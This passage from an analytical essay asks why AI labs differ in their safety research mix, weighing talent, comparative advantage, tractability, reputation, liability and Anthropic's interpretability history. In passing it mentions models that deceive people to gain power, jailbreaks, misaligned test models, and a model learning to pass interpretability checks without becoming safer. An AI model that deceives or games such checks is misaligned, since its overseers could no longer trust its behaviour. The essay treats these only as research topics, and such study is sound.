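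Mentoring tends to reproduce existing specialties. Suppose a programme has ten people who can supervise interpretability projects and two who can supervise multi-agent safety projects, and each takes three trainees. The programme trains 30 new interpretability researchers and six in multi-agent safety. The ratio stays at five to one, even if no mentor believes that interpretability matters five times as much. Counting both mentors and trainees, the gap grows from eight people to 32, and the larger specialty will also have more candidates to be the next mentors.

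Evidence from universities suggests that a mentor in the new field makes it easier to change fields. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants to doctoral programmes face a penalty for changing discipline, even though they have little expertise or reputation to lose. A recommendation letter from someone who publishes in the new field seemed to remove about three quarters of the penalty, though the evidence is only suggestive. Admitted students who had changed discipline were less likely to graduate than other students and no more likely to produce exceptional research. A newcomer to AI safety with a good interpretability mentor may therefore have an easier start than one who wants to work on a topic with no established supervisors.

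All labs recruit from this pool, so a shortage of multi-agent specialists could keep that category small across the industry without making labs differ. Labs would differ only if some had better access to certain specialists than others. Mentoring can provide that access because staff see trainees at work before hiring them, which gives a lab whose staff mentor many interpretability projects an advantage in recruiting from those projects. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, is also a MATS mentor.

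But labs also help to decide which specialists exist. The Anthropic Fellows Program accepts about 1.6 per cent of its more than 2,000 applicants, according to figures that cleverhack takes from a guide published in May 2026. With so many candidates, Anthropic can choose which skills to develop, and it could train more people in robustness if it thought that work urgent. A shortage of specialists limits what a lab can do this year, but if the shortage lasts five years, it may be a result of the lab's own choices about what to teach.

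### Did the work move with the person?

If researchers take their specialties with them when they change employers, their moves should change the research mix at both labs. In the best-known case, Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, joined Anthropic the same month and announced plans for a team to continue Superalignment's mission. Its topics would include supervising very capable systems, automating alignment research, and training a stronger model with a weak supervisor, which was the problem behind the experiment with GPT-2 and GPT-4.

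Judging by team lists, the work moved with Leike from OpenAI to Anthropic. By late 2025, Arb Research listed Leike as head of Anthropic's Scalable Alignment team, while OpenAI had no named successor to Superalignment. Arb also named Leike among the people working on alignment during a model's early training, and listed with them *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a paper on training a model with labels it produces itself. That method is a natural next step for someone who wants to supervise systems too capable for people to judge.

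Leike had also kept the same interests in the earlier move from DeepMind to OpenAI, since recursive reward modelling, which Leike proposed in about 2018, had the same aim. Geoffrey Irving, who proposed debate while at OpenAI, also kept working on it after leaving. By 2025 he was at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and that year he and Jonah Brown-Cohen of Google DeepMind co-wrote *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a new version of the method.

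These careers are good evidence that researchers take their topics with them when they change labs, but weaker evidence that a lab's staff determine its research mix. OpenAI had apparently begun giving the Superalignment team too little computing power before Leike left, so the change in priorities may have caused his departure. Anthropic already knew about the problem before Leike joined, since its researchers had published work on supervising very capable systems in 2022. Ideas can also spread without researchers changing labs. Arb Research's list for 2025 includes two follow-ups to the GPT-2 and GPT-4 experiment, both by people outside OpenAI and Anthropic.

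Andrea Vallone's move from OpenAI to Anthropic in early 2026 is a cleaner case for comparing the talent explanation with product synergy. At OpenAI, Vallone led research on how its models should behave, including how ChatGPT should respond to people in distress. That problem is most pressing for a company with a huge consumer chatbot. If products determine the research mix, we would expect OpenAI to replace Vallone and keep working on the problem, and Anthropic to assign Vallone to work its business customers need. If talent determines it, research on distressed users would grow at Anthropic and fade at OpenAI. An outsider would need staff numbers for both labs before and after the move to tell which happened, since one person's papers could appear under a new employer without any wider change.

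Researchers' moves between labs are hard to interpret because they are rarely random. People leave labs that have lost interest in their work and join labs that want it. The most informative departures would have causes unrelated to research, such as illness or a partner's new job. Choi and colleagues used premature deaths to study start-ups for this reason, but there are far too few senior safety researchers for a similar study.

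Researchers' job moves can also turn a small difference between labs into a large one. If Anthropic is slightly better known for interpretability, specialists will prefer to join it, which makes it even better known. The initial difference might have come from a belief about danger, but its final size would depend mostly on where researchers wanted to work.

### Comparative advantage

Two labs with the same beliefs should sometimes do different research because their skills differ. David Ricardo used this reasoning in 1817 to explain trade between countries. Suppose Lab A and Lab B each have one team, and both labs consider interpretability and robustness important. Lab A's team is experienced in interpretability and can produce either 6 units of interpretability research or 3 units of robustness research in a year. Lab B's team can produce 2 units of either.

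| | Lab A | Lab B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Both labs split their time evenly** | | | |
| Interpretability | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| Robustness | 1.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| **Each lab follows its comparative advantage** | | | |
| Interpretability | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Robustness | 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 |

In the lower half of the table, Lab B does only robustness and Lab A spends one sixth of its time on it. Together they produce as much robustness research as before and one more unit of interpretability. Lab A is better at both subjects, but Lab B has the comparative advantage in robustness because it gives up only 1 unit of interpretability for each unit of robustness, while Lab A gives up 2.

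The two labs agree about everything, but an observer might conclude from their different mixes that Lab B fears hackers and Lab A fears deceptive models. Their beliefs could still change what they do. Both labs should do only robustness if they think a unit of it is worth more than 2 units of interpretability, and only interpretability if they think it is worth less than 1. Between these values, specialising is best, and the labs could become considerably more worried about attacks without having any reason to change their mixes.

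The example assumes that each lab cares about the total and not just its own results. Competing companies might not, but they may still specialise out of self-interest. If recruits and other researchers give a lab credit for good work on either subject, Lab A will earn more credit from interpretability because it is so productive there. But self-interest may not produce the right total. If interpretability brings much more credit than robustness, both labs will do interpretability and neither will do the work that protects models from attack.

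The labs must also share their results. If Lab A keeps its interpretability methods secret, Lab B has given up its own unit of interpretability and received nothing in return. Labs do share some results. Arb Research's list for Anthropic includes free software for tracing a model's internal steps and Petri, a free tool for auditing models. But Delaney and colleagues suspected labs of withholding robustness research, and Sam Marks of Anthropic has admitted to publishing less than before. A lab that expects its rivals to publish less has more reason to cover every subject itself.

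Finally, each lab has to know roughly what the others plan to do. Google DeepMind has published a detailed safety plan, and Anthropic has published a list of research directions it recommends to the wider field. OpenAI had no public alignment agenda in late 2025, so its rivals would have had to guess its plans from its papers or ask its staff. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in a joint exercise in 2025, which shows they can cooperate on safety work, but agreeing on who will study what would take more coordination.

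Any division of labour among the labs seems limited. In 2025, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI all had interpretability teams and people working on dangerous capabilities. If they had specialised as fully as Lab B in the example, at least one would have left interpretability to the others.

Much of this duplication is unavoidable, because a lab can't get all the safety work it needs from others. Once someone publishes a general method for finding deceptive behaviour, it is as useful to OpenAI as to Anthropic. But somebody still has to train and test each new GPT model and build its filters, and outsiders usually lack the access to do so. Comparative advantage should therefore matter most for general methods and least for work on a lab's own models. The 2024 count fits this pattern reasonably well, since all three labs trained models from human feedback while Anthropic stood out in interpretability.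 But Anthropic probably became good at interpretability because its first researchers had already worked on it, so comparative advantage explains why it makes sense for the company to continue that work, but not how it got its lead.

### Work that needs a lab

As a group, labs have advantages over universities: the most capable models, full access to their weights and training records, and very large computing budgets. In its 2023 statement *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gave access to advanced models as a reason for building them. The company argued that some of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human ability, and that some safety methods, including debate, work only with large models.

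The argument is plausible for several kinds of research. A university can't test an unreleased model for dangerous abilities, and can't see how a training run at OpenAI produced a fault. The comparison with conference papers also supports the argument, since labs gave larger shares of their safety work to evaluations and human feedback than academics did. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the argument, though, because it justifies building the products the company sells. A lab that chose its research by this rule would also leave outsiders the work they could do equally well.

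Interpretability doesn't fit this explanation well. Delaney and colleagues noted that researchers can improve its methods without the largest models, and it made up similar shares of labs' and universities' safety papers. Some projects do need inside access. In 2025, for instance, Anthropic traced the internal steps Claude 3.5 Haiku takes to answer questions, and it has never released that model's weights. Work on small public models needs no such access, so a lab that does a lot of it must have another reason.

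All three labs have advanced models, so this advantage can't explain most of the differences between them unless one lab gives its safety researchers much better access than another. Leike's complaint about computing power at OpenAI suggests that such differences in access exist. A safety team with little computing power may choose projects that run on small models, and an outsider could easily mistake that choice for a judgement about which dangers matter.

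### Tractability

A lab may also choose a problem because it can make progress on it. Suppose a lab considers loss of control three times as important as misuse, but thinks a year of research achieves five times as much against misuse. Multiplying importance by progress gives another researcher a value of 3 on loss of control and 5 on misuse, so the lab should hire for misuse to reduce total risk the most. A lab that reasons this way can end up doing more research on the danger it considers less important.

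Easy problems can also attract more people than this calculation justifies. Researchers need results to get jobs and promotions, and problems with clear tests produce results sooner. Myers presents a 2011 model by the economist Daron Acemoglu of why competition makes this worse. In the model, a researcher divides time between a problem that people will pay to solve now and one that may replace it later.

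Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that the later problem will replace the current one, and an 80 per cent chance that a competitor will have overtaken the researcher by then. A success on the current problem is worth 1 immediately, plus 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 for the chance that the problem still matters later and the researcher still leads. A success on the later problem is worth only 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the researcher gains 11 times as much from the current problem.

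The difference is smaller for the field as a whole, because the field also benefits when a competitor builds on the earlier success. If each success improves on the last by half, this benefit adds 0.5 × 0.8 × 1.5 = 0.6 to both values. The current problem is then worth 1.7 to the field and the later one 0.7, a ratio of about 2.4. With no competitors, the researcher's ratio would be only 3. Researchers therefore have less reason to prepare for a future problem when they are more likely to be overtaken.

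In AI safety, faults that users already notice resemble the current problem, and supervising systems far more capable than people resembles the later one. The economist Samuel Kortum noted in a comment on Acemoglu's paper that scientists in a crowded field also learn from one another, which may offset some of the competition. Myers points out that high switching costs can be useful, because researchers who are stuck in an unfashionable subject will already be working on it if it turns out to matter.

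Short training programmes give researchers another reason to choose tractable problems. In 12 weeks, a MATS participant can build a detector for deceptive answers and measure how often it works, but can't find out whether debate would keep a superhuman system honest. People who enter the field this way learn the skills that short projects teach, and labs then hire them for those skills.

A clear test can encourage papers. Unlearning, which aims to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, is an example, because experimenters can quickly check whether a model still answers dangerous questions. For 2025, Arb Research lists 18 outputs on unlearning from an estimated 10 to 50 full-time researchers. It lists the same number for iterative alignment, a far larger area that includes most training from human feedback. It also cites a critique that existing tests of unlearning are inconclusive, so quick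 results may not mean real progress. But the three labs had only two unlearning papers between them in the 2024 count, so the convenient test seems to have attracted outside researchers more than it attracted the labs.

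## Is the mix chosen to impress recruits, customers and regulators?

A lab can gain from safety research even if nobody uses the results, because outsiders may think better of a company that does it. Delaney and colleagues expected a reputation for safety to help a company hire the best people and win customers. They cited surveys in which most respondents worried about AI risks and supported efforts to reduce them. If reputation explains the mix, labs will favour research that impresses the people they depend on.

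### When a signal is informative

Michael Spence set out the theory of signalling in 1973, using education as the example. Employers can't see how productive an applicant will be. Suppose some applicants are worth 1 to an employer and others are worth 2. A year of education costs the first group 1 but the second group only 0.5, because they find studying easier. Employers pay 2 to anyone with at least a year and a half of education and 1 to everyone else. Studying that long would leave a less productive applicant with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, which is less than the wage of 1 available without it, but would leave a more productive applicant with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so only the more productive applicants gain by studying.

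Employers can then tell the two groups apart by their education, even if it teaches nothing useful. But if employers asked for only half a year of education, both groups would get it, and employers couldn't tell them apart. A signal is informative only if it isn't worth sending for those who lack the quality.

A safety project costs a lab *C*. The lab gains *R* from looking careful and places a value *V* on making AI safer. A careful lab does the project if *R* + *V* is greater than *C*. A lab that cares only about its image has a *V* of zero, so it does the project only if *R* alone is greater than *C*. If *C* is 10, *R* is 6 and the careful lab's *V* is 8, only the careful lab does the project. If admiration for this kind of research grows until *R* is 12, both labs do it, and outsiders can no longer use it to tell them apart.

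Easy publicity fails this test because any lab can publish a blog post about the dangers of AI. OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team a fifth of its computing power was also easy to make, and only handing over the computing power would have been a costly signal. Research papers fall in between. They take skilled people months of work, but safety staff are such a small part of every large lab that even a company interested mainly in its image could probably afford to fund some.

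### What each audience wants

Recruits are the audience best able to judge technical work. Delaney and colleagues thought impressive interpretability papers would help with hiring, although most customers would never notice them. Such papers are a good signal of talent, because a lab without able researchers would struggle to produce them. They are a weaker signal of concern about catastrophe, since a lab might hire the same people to understand and improve its products. OpenAI and Google DeepMind recruit from much the same pool as Anthropic, so the wish to impress recruits doesn't by itself explain why Anthropic published more interpretability research. Delaney and colleagues said Anthropic's values and history might be the reason.

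Safety research can help a company's public image by preventing failures that customers would notice. Training from human feedback makes a chatbot less likely to insult them, and robustness research might have spared Microsoft the embarrassment caused by its Sydney chatbot. Research on debate doesn't help a company's image until the method works in a product.

Regulators want tests and explanations. Delaney and colleagues judged how each category of research would affect a company's reputation and its dealings with regulators.

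| Category | Papers | Reputation | Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training from human feedback | 31 | Fewer offensive answers | Fewer outputs that the law may forbid |
| Interpretability | 19 | Helps hiring; weak with customers | Helps meet rules on explanation, but may hasten them |
| Robustness | 10 | Fewer erratic failures in public | May be needed in medicine, driving and defence |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Supports claims of safety, unless the model fails | Increasingly compulsory |
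| Power-seeking | 3 | Small, since most of the danger lies ahead | Hard to regulate directly |
| Honesty | 3 | Builds trust, for example in healthcare | Strict rules unlikely soon |
| Safety by design | 2 | Little public attention | Hard to require before it works |
| Unlearning | 2 | Prevents embarrassing leaks | Helps with privacy law and safety arguments |
| Deliberately misaligned test models | 1 | May cause alarm | May bring new rules or liability |
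| Multi-agent safety | 0 | Weak, since blame is hard to assign | Responsibility too unclear for simple rules |
| Controlling untrusted AI | 0 | Matters mainly to experts | No relevant rules known in 2024 |

Human feedback, robustness, safety evaluations, honesty and unlearning could all improve a company's public reputation, and they account for 55 of the 80 papers. Interpretability, which appeals to recruits, accounts for another 19. The other five categories account for the remaining six.

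Usefulness to products fits the counts about as well as reputation does, because research that prevents embarrassment usually improves the product too. The two explanations predict different amounts of work on multi-agent safety, which would help companies sell AI agents but earns little credit, and on unlearning, which prevents leaks without making a model more useful. The count has two papers on unlearning and none on multi-agent safety, which slightly favours reputation. But two papers are weak evidence, and the search missed DeepMind's multi-agent work. Delaney and colleagues also published their judgements together with the counts, so hindsight may have improved the fit.

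### Tests that regulators can use

The European Union's AI Act requires developers to evaluate the safety of some general-purpose models. Delaney and colleagues expected companies to develop the necessary tests themselves, partly to influence what regulators accept. This can be harmless, since a developer knows technical details that outsiders don't. But a company could also design a test that looks rigorous yet is easy to pass. Safe and dangerous models would both pass it, so a regulator would learn nothing from the result, just as an employer would learn nothing from Spence's half year of education. Paying an outside firm to write the test solves only part of the problem, because a firm that wants more business has a reason to be lenient.

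Pressure from regulators might explain why labs with different histories took up tests for dangerous abilities at about the same time, since they all faced the same governments. Founders' backgrounds could not explain this. But the order of events doesn't show whether regulators prompted the tests. Anthropic published its policy built around such tests in September 2023, a month before President Biden ordered developers of the most advanced systems to give the US government their test results, and before the EU had adopted its AI Act. Labs may have anticipated the rules, or governments may have borrowed the idea from the labs.

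Possible rules requiring companies to explain AI decisions give labs a reason to do interpretability research, but also a reason to avoid it. Lawmakers may hesitate to demand something that no company can do, so a lab that makes progress could make burdensome rules more likely. Delaney and colleagues describe a related case in which China's 2023 draft rules required AI-generated content to be "true and accurate", but the final version dropped the phrase, probably because no developer could have complied.

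### Liability for known faults

Research that exposes faults can also hurt a lab in court. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care, and evidence that it knew of the danger makes this easier. Delaney and colleagues expected this risk to help deter labs from working with misaligned test models, but later work contradicted that forecast.

A calculation shows how strong the deterrent could be. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of containing a fault that would cause $100 million of harm, so the expected harm is $10 million. A company that never looked for the fault has a 20 per cent chance of losing the resulting lawsuit, so it expects to pay $2 million. A company that found the fault but couldn't fix it has an 80 per cent chance of losing, which raises the expected payment to $8 million. If research has a chance *f* of leading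 to a fix, a company that does it expects to pay $8 million × (1 − *f*). Research therefore lowers the company's expected legal costs only if *f* is above 75 per cent.

Strict liability would remove this deterrent. Under that rule, a company pays for the harm its product causes, however careful it was. In the example, it would expect to pay $10 million without the research and $10 million × (1 − *f*) with it, so any chance of a fix would lower the expected payment. Kahn (2026), in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies*, reports growing support for the rule as a way to make AI companies take safety more seriously, but warns that it might not work and could hold back open-source AI or push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. Negligence law may also deter research less than the example suggests, because a court can decide that failing to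 test a product was careless.

Many of the current lawsuits are about harm to individual users. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims alleging that chatbots from companies including OpenAI and Google encouraged people to harm themselves. These cases give labs a strong reason to study conversations with vulnerable users. Counts of research on large-scale risks mostly exclude such work, so a lab could do a lot of it in response to liability and barely change its measured mix.

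### OpenAI's choice of words

If labs shape their safety work to please an audience, they may describe it differently to different audiences. In *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026) tested this on OpenAI's writing from December 2015 to July 2025. They compared 424 articles on the company's website with 180 publications, most of them research papers, and counted words related to ethics, safety and risk.

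Some form of the word "ethics" appeared in 16 of the web articles (3.8 per cent) and 31 of the publications (17.2 per cent). Most uses were incidental. The web article that used the word most announced a new compliance officer and gave his former job title at Uber. OpenAI had labelled 52 research articles "Ethics & Safety", but only seven of them mentioned ethics in the text. On the website, mentions of "safe" and "safety" rose to 687 in 2024, compared with seven for ethics.

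Wilfley and colleagues conclude that OpenAI came to discuss ethics in terms of safety and risk. They see this as ethics-washing, which means using moral language to protect a reputation without accepting real constraints. They suggest that having academic readers and outside co-authors encourages the company to discuss ethics explicitly. Two of the three publications that used the word "ethics" most had co-authors from other organisations.

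But publications could mention ethics more often than web articles because they are longer. Suppose every stretch of text as long as a typical web article has the same 3.8 per cent chance of mentioning ethics. A document five times as long would then have a chance of 1 − 0.962⁵, or about 18 per cent, which is very close to the figure for publications. Research papers are often several times longer than company announcements, and Wilfley and colleagues describe no adjustment for length. The outside co-authors may also have introduced the vocabulary.

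OpenAI's word choices are even weaker evidence of motive. "Safety" and "risk" are far more common than "ethics" even in its papers for specialists, where the language of safety should fade if OpenAI used it only to reassure the public. The study covers one company, so it can't show whether Anthropic or Google DeepMind writes differently. It also measures vocabulary, not effort, and some words are misleading. "Policy" was frequent in 2017 and 2018 mainly because reinforcement learning researchers use it for an agent's rule for choosing actions.

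The study does show which subjects OpenAI wants the public to associate with it. This matters for the research mix mainly because it can influence what counts as safety research. Wilfley and colleagues argue that a company that talks about safety and rarely about ethics may give more prestige to staff who work on technical risk than to those who study discrimination or effects on workers. They didn't measure staffing, so this remains a hypothesis.

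### What a safety scorecard rewards

Scorecards let outsiders who can't judge technical papers compare labs, and a lab that wants to look safe has an obvious reason to aim for a good grade. For the summer 2026 edition of its scorecard, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies, using 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts graded the companies, though not every expert graded every area, and the institute averaged their grades.

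Only one of the 37 indicators measures published technical safety research. It belongs to an area called existential safety, whose three other indicators cover the company's strategy, its monitoring of models used internally, and its support for outside researchers. The graders could weight these as they liked, but with equal weights, technical research would make up a quarter of that area's grade and about 4 per cent of the overall grade. A lab that improved its research from an F to an A would then gain about 0.17 points overall, on a scale where an A is worth 4. That is less than half of Anthropic's 0.38-point lead over OpenAI.

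A lab has easier ways to raise its grade than changing its research mix. Ten indicators cover information sharing, including whether the company answered the institute's own questionnaire. The advice to the three leading labs is mostly about governance, such as setting measurable limits on risk and making clear who can stop a release. The only recommendation clearly about the balance of research is that Anthropic take prevention as seriously as interpretability and other ways of detecting faults.

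That advice suggests that interpretability impresses these graders less than it does recruits. One of them objected to making it the main safety strategy because "detection is not prevention", and because researchers who study a model's internals may neglect how people use it. Anthropic and OpenAI both received a D+ for existential safety, although Anthropic had published more interpretability papers. The graders still placed the top three labs above the rest in this area, and credited their record of research and support for outsiders. Doing some recognised safety research therefore helps a lab's grade, but specialising in interpretability seems to add little.

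If the index influenced research, labs should move towards what it rewards. They could have done so, since 35 of the 37 indicators came from the previous edition. But the main report describes no lab that changed its research because of a grade. Meta rose from sixth to fourth place after it published a more detailed safety framework and ran more evaluations. The graders linked its change of attitude to new leadership, and new laws in the United States and Europe gave it other reasons to publish. The leading labs also weakened earlier safety commitments even though this counted against them, so they are evidently willing to accept a poor mark from the institute.

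Another weakness of the index as a signal is that it depends mostly on public information. The institute admits that it often can't tell a lab with poor safety practices from one that discloses little. A lab can improve its grade by publishing work it was already doing. Graders also found that the outside tests Delaney and colleagues had worried about in 2024 were still not fully independent. Some testers, including those for OpenAI and Google DeepMind, received money from the developer. One grader complained of "safety-washing", in which companies market their products as safer than rivals' although they differ only marginally on the largest risks.

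### Warnings about their own products

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent tests before release. Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the Associated Press that the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own safety rules (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public, and midterm elections were approaching.

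The report gives the example of Jacob Coxon, an engineer who left Anthropic that month and called for a pause in AI development. The agency says the companies used the attention to promote their safety work and present themselves as the industry's cautious leaders, just as they needed new capital.

Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, argues that talk of threats to humanity's existence suits the companies because it draws attention away from harm that is already happening, especially the military use of AI. If labs also chose research for this purpose, they would publish a lot about future catastrophes and little about the effects of products in use. Strauss and colleagues did find few company papers on risks after release, but a lab that sincerely considered catastrophe the greater danger would publish the same mix.

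An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had called for regulation for several years. This is evidence against the idea that the share sale explains the warnings. The timing argument is even stronger for the research, because Anthropic's interpretability work began long before any listing was near. OpenAI's spokesperson pointed out that the company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. A pause is stronger evidence than a speech because it delays products and leaves expensive computers idle, although a company can also pause because it fears a lawsuit.

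Warnings can also hurt the company that gives them. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a hoax, so a company that repeats the warnings may annoy a government whose goodwill it needs. It may also frighten customers and investors. But these drawbacks apply to sincere and insincere companies alike. By Spence's reasoning, the warnings are evidence of what a company believes only if an insincere company would lose more or gain less by giving them.

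### Doing research and promoting it

Concern for reputation explains which safety research labs publish better than it explains which research they do. A lab that wanted only to impress outsiders would have little reason to do safety research in secret. Delaney and colleagues suspected that labs had unpublished robustness research, and the need to protect a product or prevent misuse more easily explains such work.

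Interpretability seems to account for a larger share of the field's papers than of its staff, as the reputation explanation predicts. But the same gap could arise because labs keep more of their other work secret, or because interpretability results are easier to turn into papers. To separate these causes, an outsider would need to see how a lab decides which finished projects to publish and promote. If managers promoted interpretability to the press and in prominent blog posts but kept equally harmless results from other categories in internal documents, reputation would be the more likely reason.

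A lab may also want a reputation for safety because it believes AI is dangerous. Researchers who fear a catastrophe may prefer to work for a company that shares their concern, and a government is more likely to take a warning seriously from a lab it trusts. The concerned lab then values its reputation more than a rival interested only in sales does. In the earlier example, its *R* might be 9 while the rival's stayed at 6. Seeking a reputation for safety would then be weak evidence of concern, unless the rival could earn even more revenue from the same reputation.

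Anthropic's early plan to persuade the world to stop if safety proved close to impossible also depends on reputation. Research can persuade people only if they notice it and trust its results, so the company would have to promote its research even if it didn't care about its image. Concern for safety and concern for reputation lead to different choices when, for example, a lab has to decide whether to publish the results of a safety test failed by a model it is about to sell.

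## Which explanation fits interpretability and studies of deliberately misaligned models?

Anthropic stands out from its rivals in interpretability and in experiments on deliberately misaligned test models. Neither has an obvious commercial use, so something other than sales may have influenced both. The interpretability programme is older than Anthropic, but the best-known early experiment on misaligned models came out in January 2024, when the company already had products to protect.

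### From image models to Claude

Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, began studying neural networks at Google, aiming to explain everything inside them, and continued this work at OpenAI and then Anthropic. Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, worked at the same three companies. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Amodei (2025) recalls that the founders made interpretability a central part of Anthropic's direction.

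Until about 2020, interpretability research mostly concerned models that recognise images. Researchers found individual neurons, the small units that make up a network, that responded to cars or to wheels. They also worked out that the car neuron relied on wheel neurons responding to the area below the car. At Anthropic, Olah's team turned to language models and soon had difficulty, because most neurons seemed to respond to many unrelated words and ideas. The team's explanation was superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has neurons by spreading each concept over many of them.

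To undo the mixing, the team used sparse autoencoders, additional models that learn to separate the activity into recognisable concepts. The team found more than 30 million concepts in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized model. Amodei thinks even a small model may contain a billion or more. If so, the team had found about 3 per cent of them at most.

Path dependence explains this history well, since the company's founders brought a research programme with them and continued it when the subject matter changed. Fear of deceptive AI is a less obvious explanation for the programme's origin, because a model that labels photographs doesn't make plans that it could hide. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Olah and Amodei co-wrote in 2016, did not include interpretability among its five main problems. But the paper shows that both were already worried about AI accidents, so Olah may have been preparing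 for more dangerous systems.

OpenAI continued some interpretability research after Olah left. In a 2023 paper, its researchers used GPT-4 to write explanations of individual neurons in GPT-2. At least three of that paper's ten authors later joined Anthropic: Jan Leike, Dan Mossing and Jeff Wu. At Anthropic, Mossing and Wu co-wrote *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026), which introduced a new interpretability method in May 2026. These moves fit the talent explanation and would have widened Anthropic's lead, but they came too late to have created it.

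Even so, interpretability may not dominate Anthropic's own safety work. In late 2026, Anthropic's *Research* page listed 35 posts from its interpretability team, 50 from its alignment team and 39 from the Frontier Red Team, which tests models for dangerous abilities. Interpretability therefore accounts for 28 per cent of these posts, about the same as its share of safety papers at the main machine-learning conferences. The comparison is rough, since a team's posts can cover several categories and Anthropic publishes much of its research on other sites. But it suggests that Anthropic has a large share of the industry's interpretability papers partly because it publishes a lot of safety research of all kinds.

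### Amodei's reasons for interpretability

Amodei's main argument for interpretability is that it could reduce risk. Training could produce a model that deceives people, and developers can't reliably detect this by questioning it. Reading the model's internal workings would give them a check that doesn't depend on its answers. This might also help against misuse, by showing what dangerous knowledge a model has and by blocking jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its safeguards. A lab could therefore invest in interpretability whether it worried more about misaligned models or malicious users.

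He also wanted evidence that would persuade other people. In April 2025 he wrote that nobody had solid real-world evidence of AI systems deceiving people to gain power, and that interpretability was the most likely way to find it.

He considered interpretability urgent because he expected it to become a reliable way to diagnose even very advanced models within five to ten years, but thought extremely powerful AI could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic was therefore "doubling down" on interpretability, aiming to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027.

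Amodei also gave scientific and commercial reasons. AI models can predict protein structures without giving biologists any insight into them, and interpretability might supply that insight. In some industries, companies can't use AI unless they can explain its decisions. For example, the law may require mortgage lenders to give reasons. Amodei said Anthropic would try to turn interpretability into a "unique advantage" in such markets.

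But Amodei mentioned this advantage while urging OpenAI and Google DeepMind to spend more on interpretability, and told them to invest if they didn't want Anthropic to have it. A company that mainly wanted to stay ahead would have little reason to give that advice. He also recommended great caution about training commercial models directly on interpretability results, because a model might learn to pass the interpretability check without becoming any safer. If Anthropic follows this advice, it gives up one way to use the research to improve its products.

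The essay is better evidence of why Anthropic expanded the programme in 2025 than of why it had one. By then the team had been working for four years, and any chief executive would look for good reasons to continue. The essay also advertised jobs on the team. The commercial plans seem to have had little effect on the team's later agenda. Its stated priorities in December 2026 were monitoring models for misalignment, finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, and basic science, and did not include explaining loan decisions.

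### The 2024 debate about motives

In 2024, plex, a user of the forum LessWrong, offered a less flattering explanation in *A Rocket–Interpretability Analogy*. The space race took 4.4 per cent of the US federal budget at its peak, according to plex, who found this surprising until a friend pointed out that landing a rocket at a chosen place on the Moon takes much the same technology as landing one on a Soviet city. In plex's view, interpretability grew for a similar reason, because labs that can see inside their models can find inefficiencies and build better models, while the researchers believe they are working purely on safety.

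The evidence for this was thin. plex cited a team that had used interpretability tests to help design a faster alternative to attention, the part of a language model that relates words to one another. One commenter replied that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement in AI that wouldn't have happened anyway. The commenter added that a paper introducing a technique is poor evidence that the technique is any good.

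Another participant suspected that the benefit was real but hard to trace. In their view, Olah's research had changed the way many people thought about neural networks, and this had probably improved their engineering, as a good mathematics textbook might. The sceptical commenter answered that companies tend to underfund work whose benefits spread widely. This is a serious problem for plex's explanation, because if every reader of Olah's papers benefits, including those at OpenAI and Google, the benefit gives Anthropic little commercial reason to pay for the research.

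Oliver Habryka proposed a different commercial motive. In his view, interpretability teaches ordinary machine-learning engineering better than other alignment research does, so young researchers who choose it can later get well-paid jobs building AI. He thought labs liked to sponsor these trainees because the labs know how to judge their work and might later move those they hire to teams that make models more capable.

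This argument combines a claim about researchers' careers with a claim about why labs pay for the work. Another commenter found the claim about careers plausible but doubted that Google DeepMind hired interpretability researchers in the hope of moving them elsewhere, though they thought this motive was possible for Anthropic's junior hires. Causation could also run the other way, with interpretability attracting people who already enjoy engineering. If Habryka's claim about labs is right, many interpretability researchers should move to product or model-building teams at the same company, which career records would help to test.

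The commenter who doubted the technical benefits thought interpretability was popular because it was tractable. Researchers can define a small project and soon find out whether it worked, whereas many other alignment problems lack both a clear starting point and quick feedback. Several people agreed but saw this as a fault, and compared the field to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there.

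Another participant guessed, based partly on personal experience, that direct commercial benefits justify funding less than half of the lab safety staff who say they focus on preventing an AI takeover. In the earlier hiring calculation, this would mean that *S*, the value of safety, was larger than *B*, the value to products. But companies may also fund these staff to improve their own reputation, so the rest of the funding doesn't measure how much the labs care about safety.

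Commenters also questioned the post's comparison with rockets. One said that less than half of the Apollo budget went on launch vehicles, and that the spacecraft, which took a similar share, had little use in nuclear war. Another thought Apollo's main purpose was to impress neutral countries with the American system. If so, the Moon landings are a better analogy for research that a lab funds for its reputation than for research that improves its products. In a later review of the post, plex mostly stood by the claim that interpretability could make AI more capable, but recognised that commenters had found other reasons for interpretability's popularity.

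All three labs can use better models, hire good engineers and choose tractable projects, so these factors don't explain why Anthropic did more interpretability than the others. According to one remark in the debate, until a research area has clear results, how much a lab invests in it may depend on what its research leaders happen to like and whether good people are free to do the work. Anthropic started with a founder who had spent years on interpretability.

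### Google DeepMind abandons full understanding

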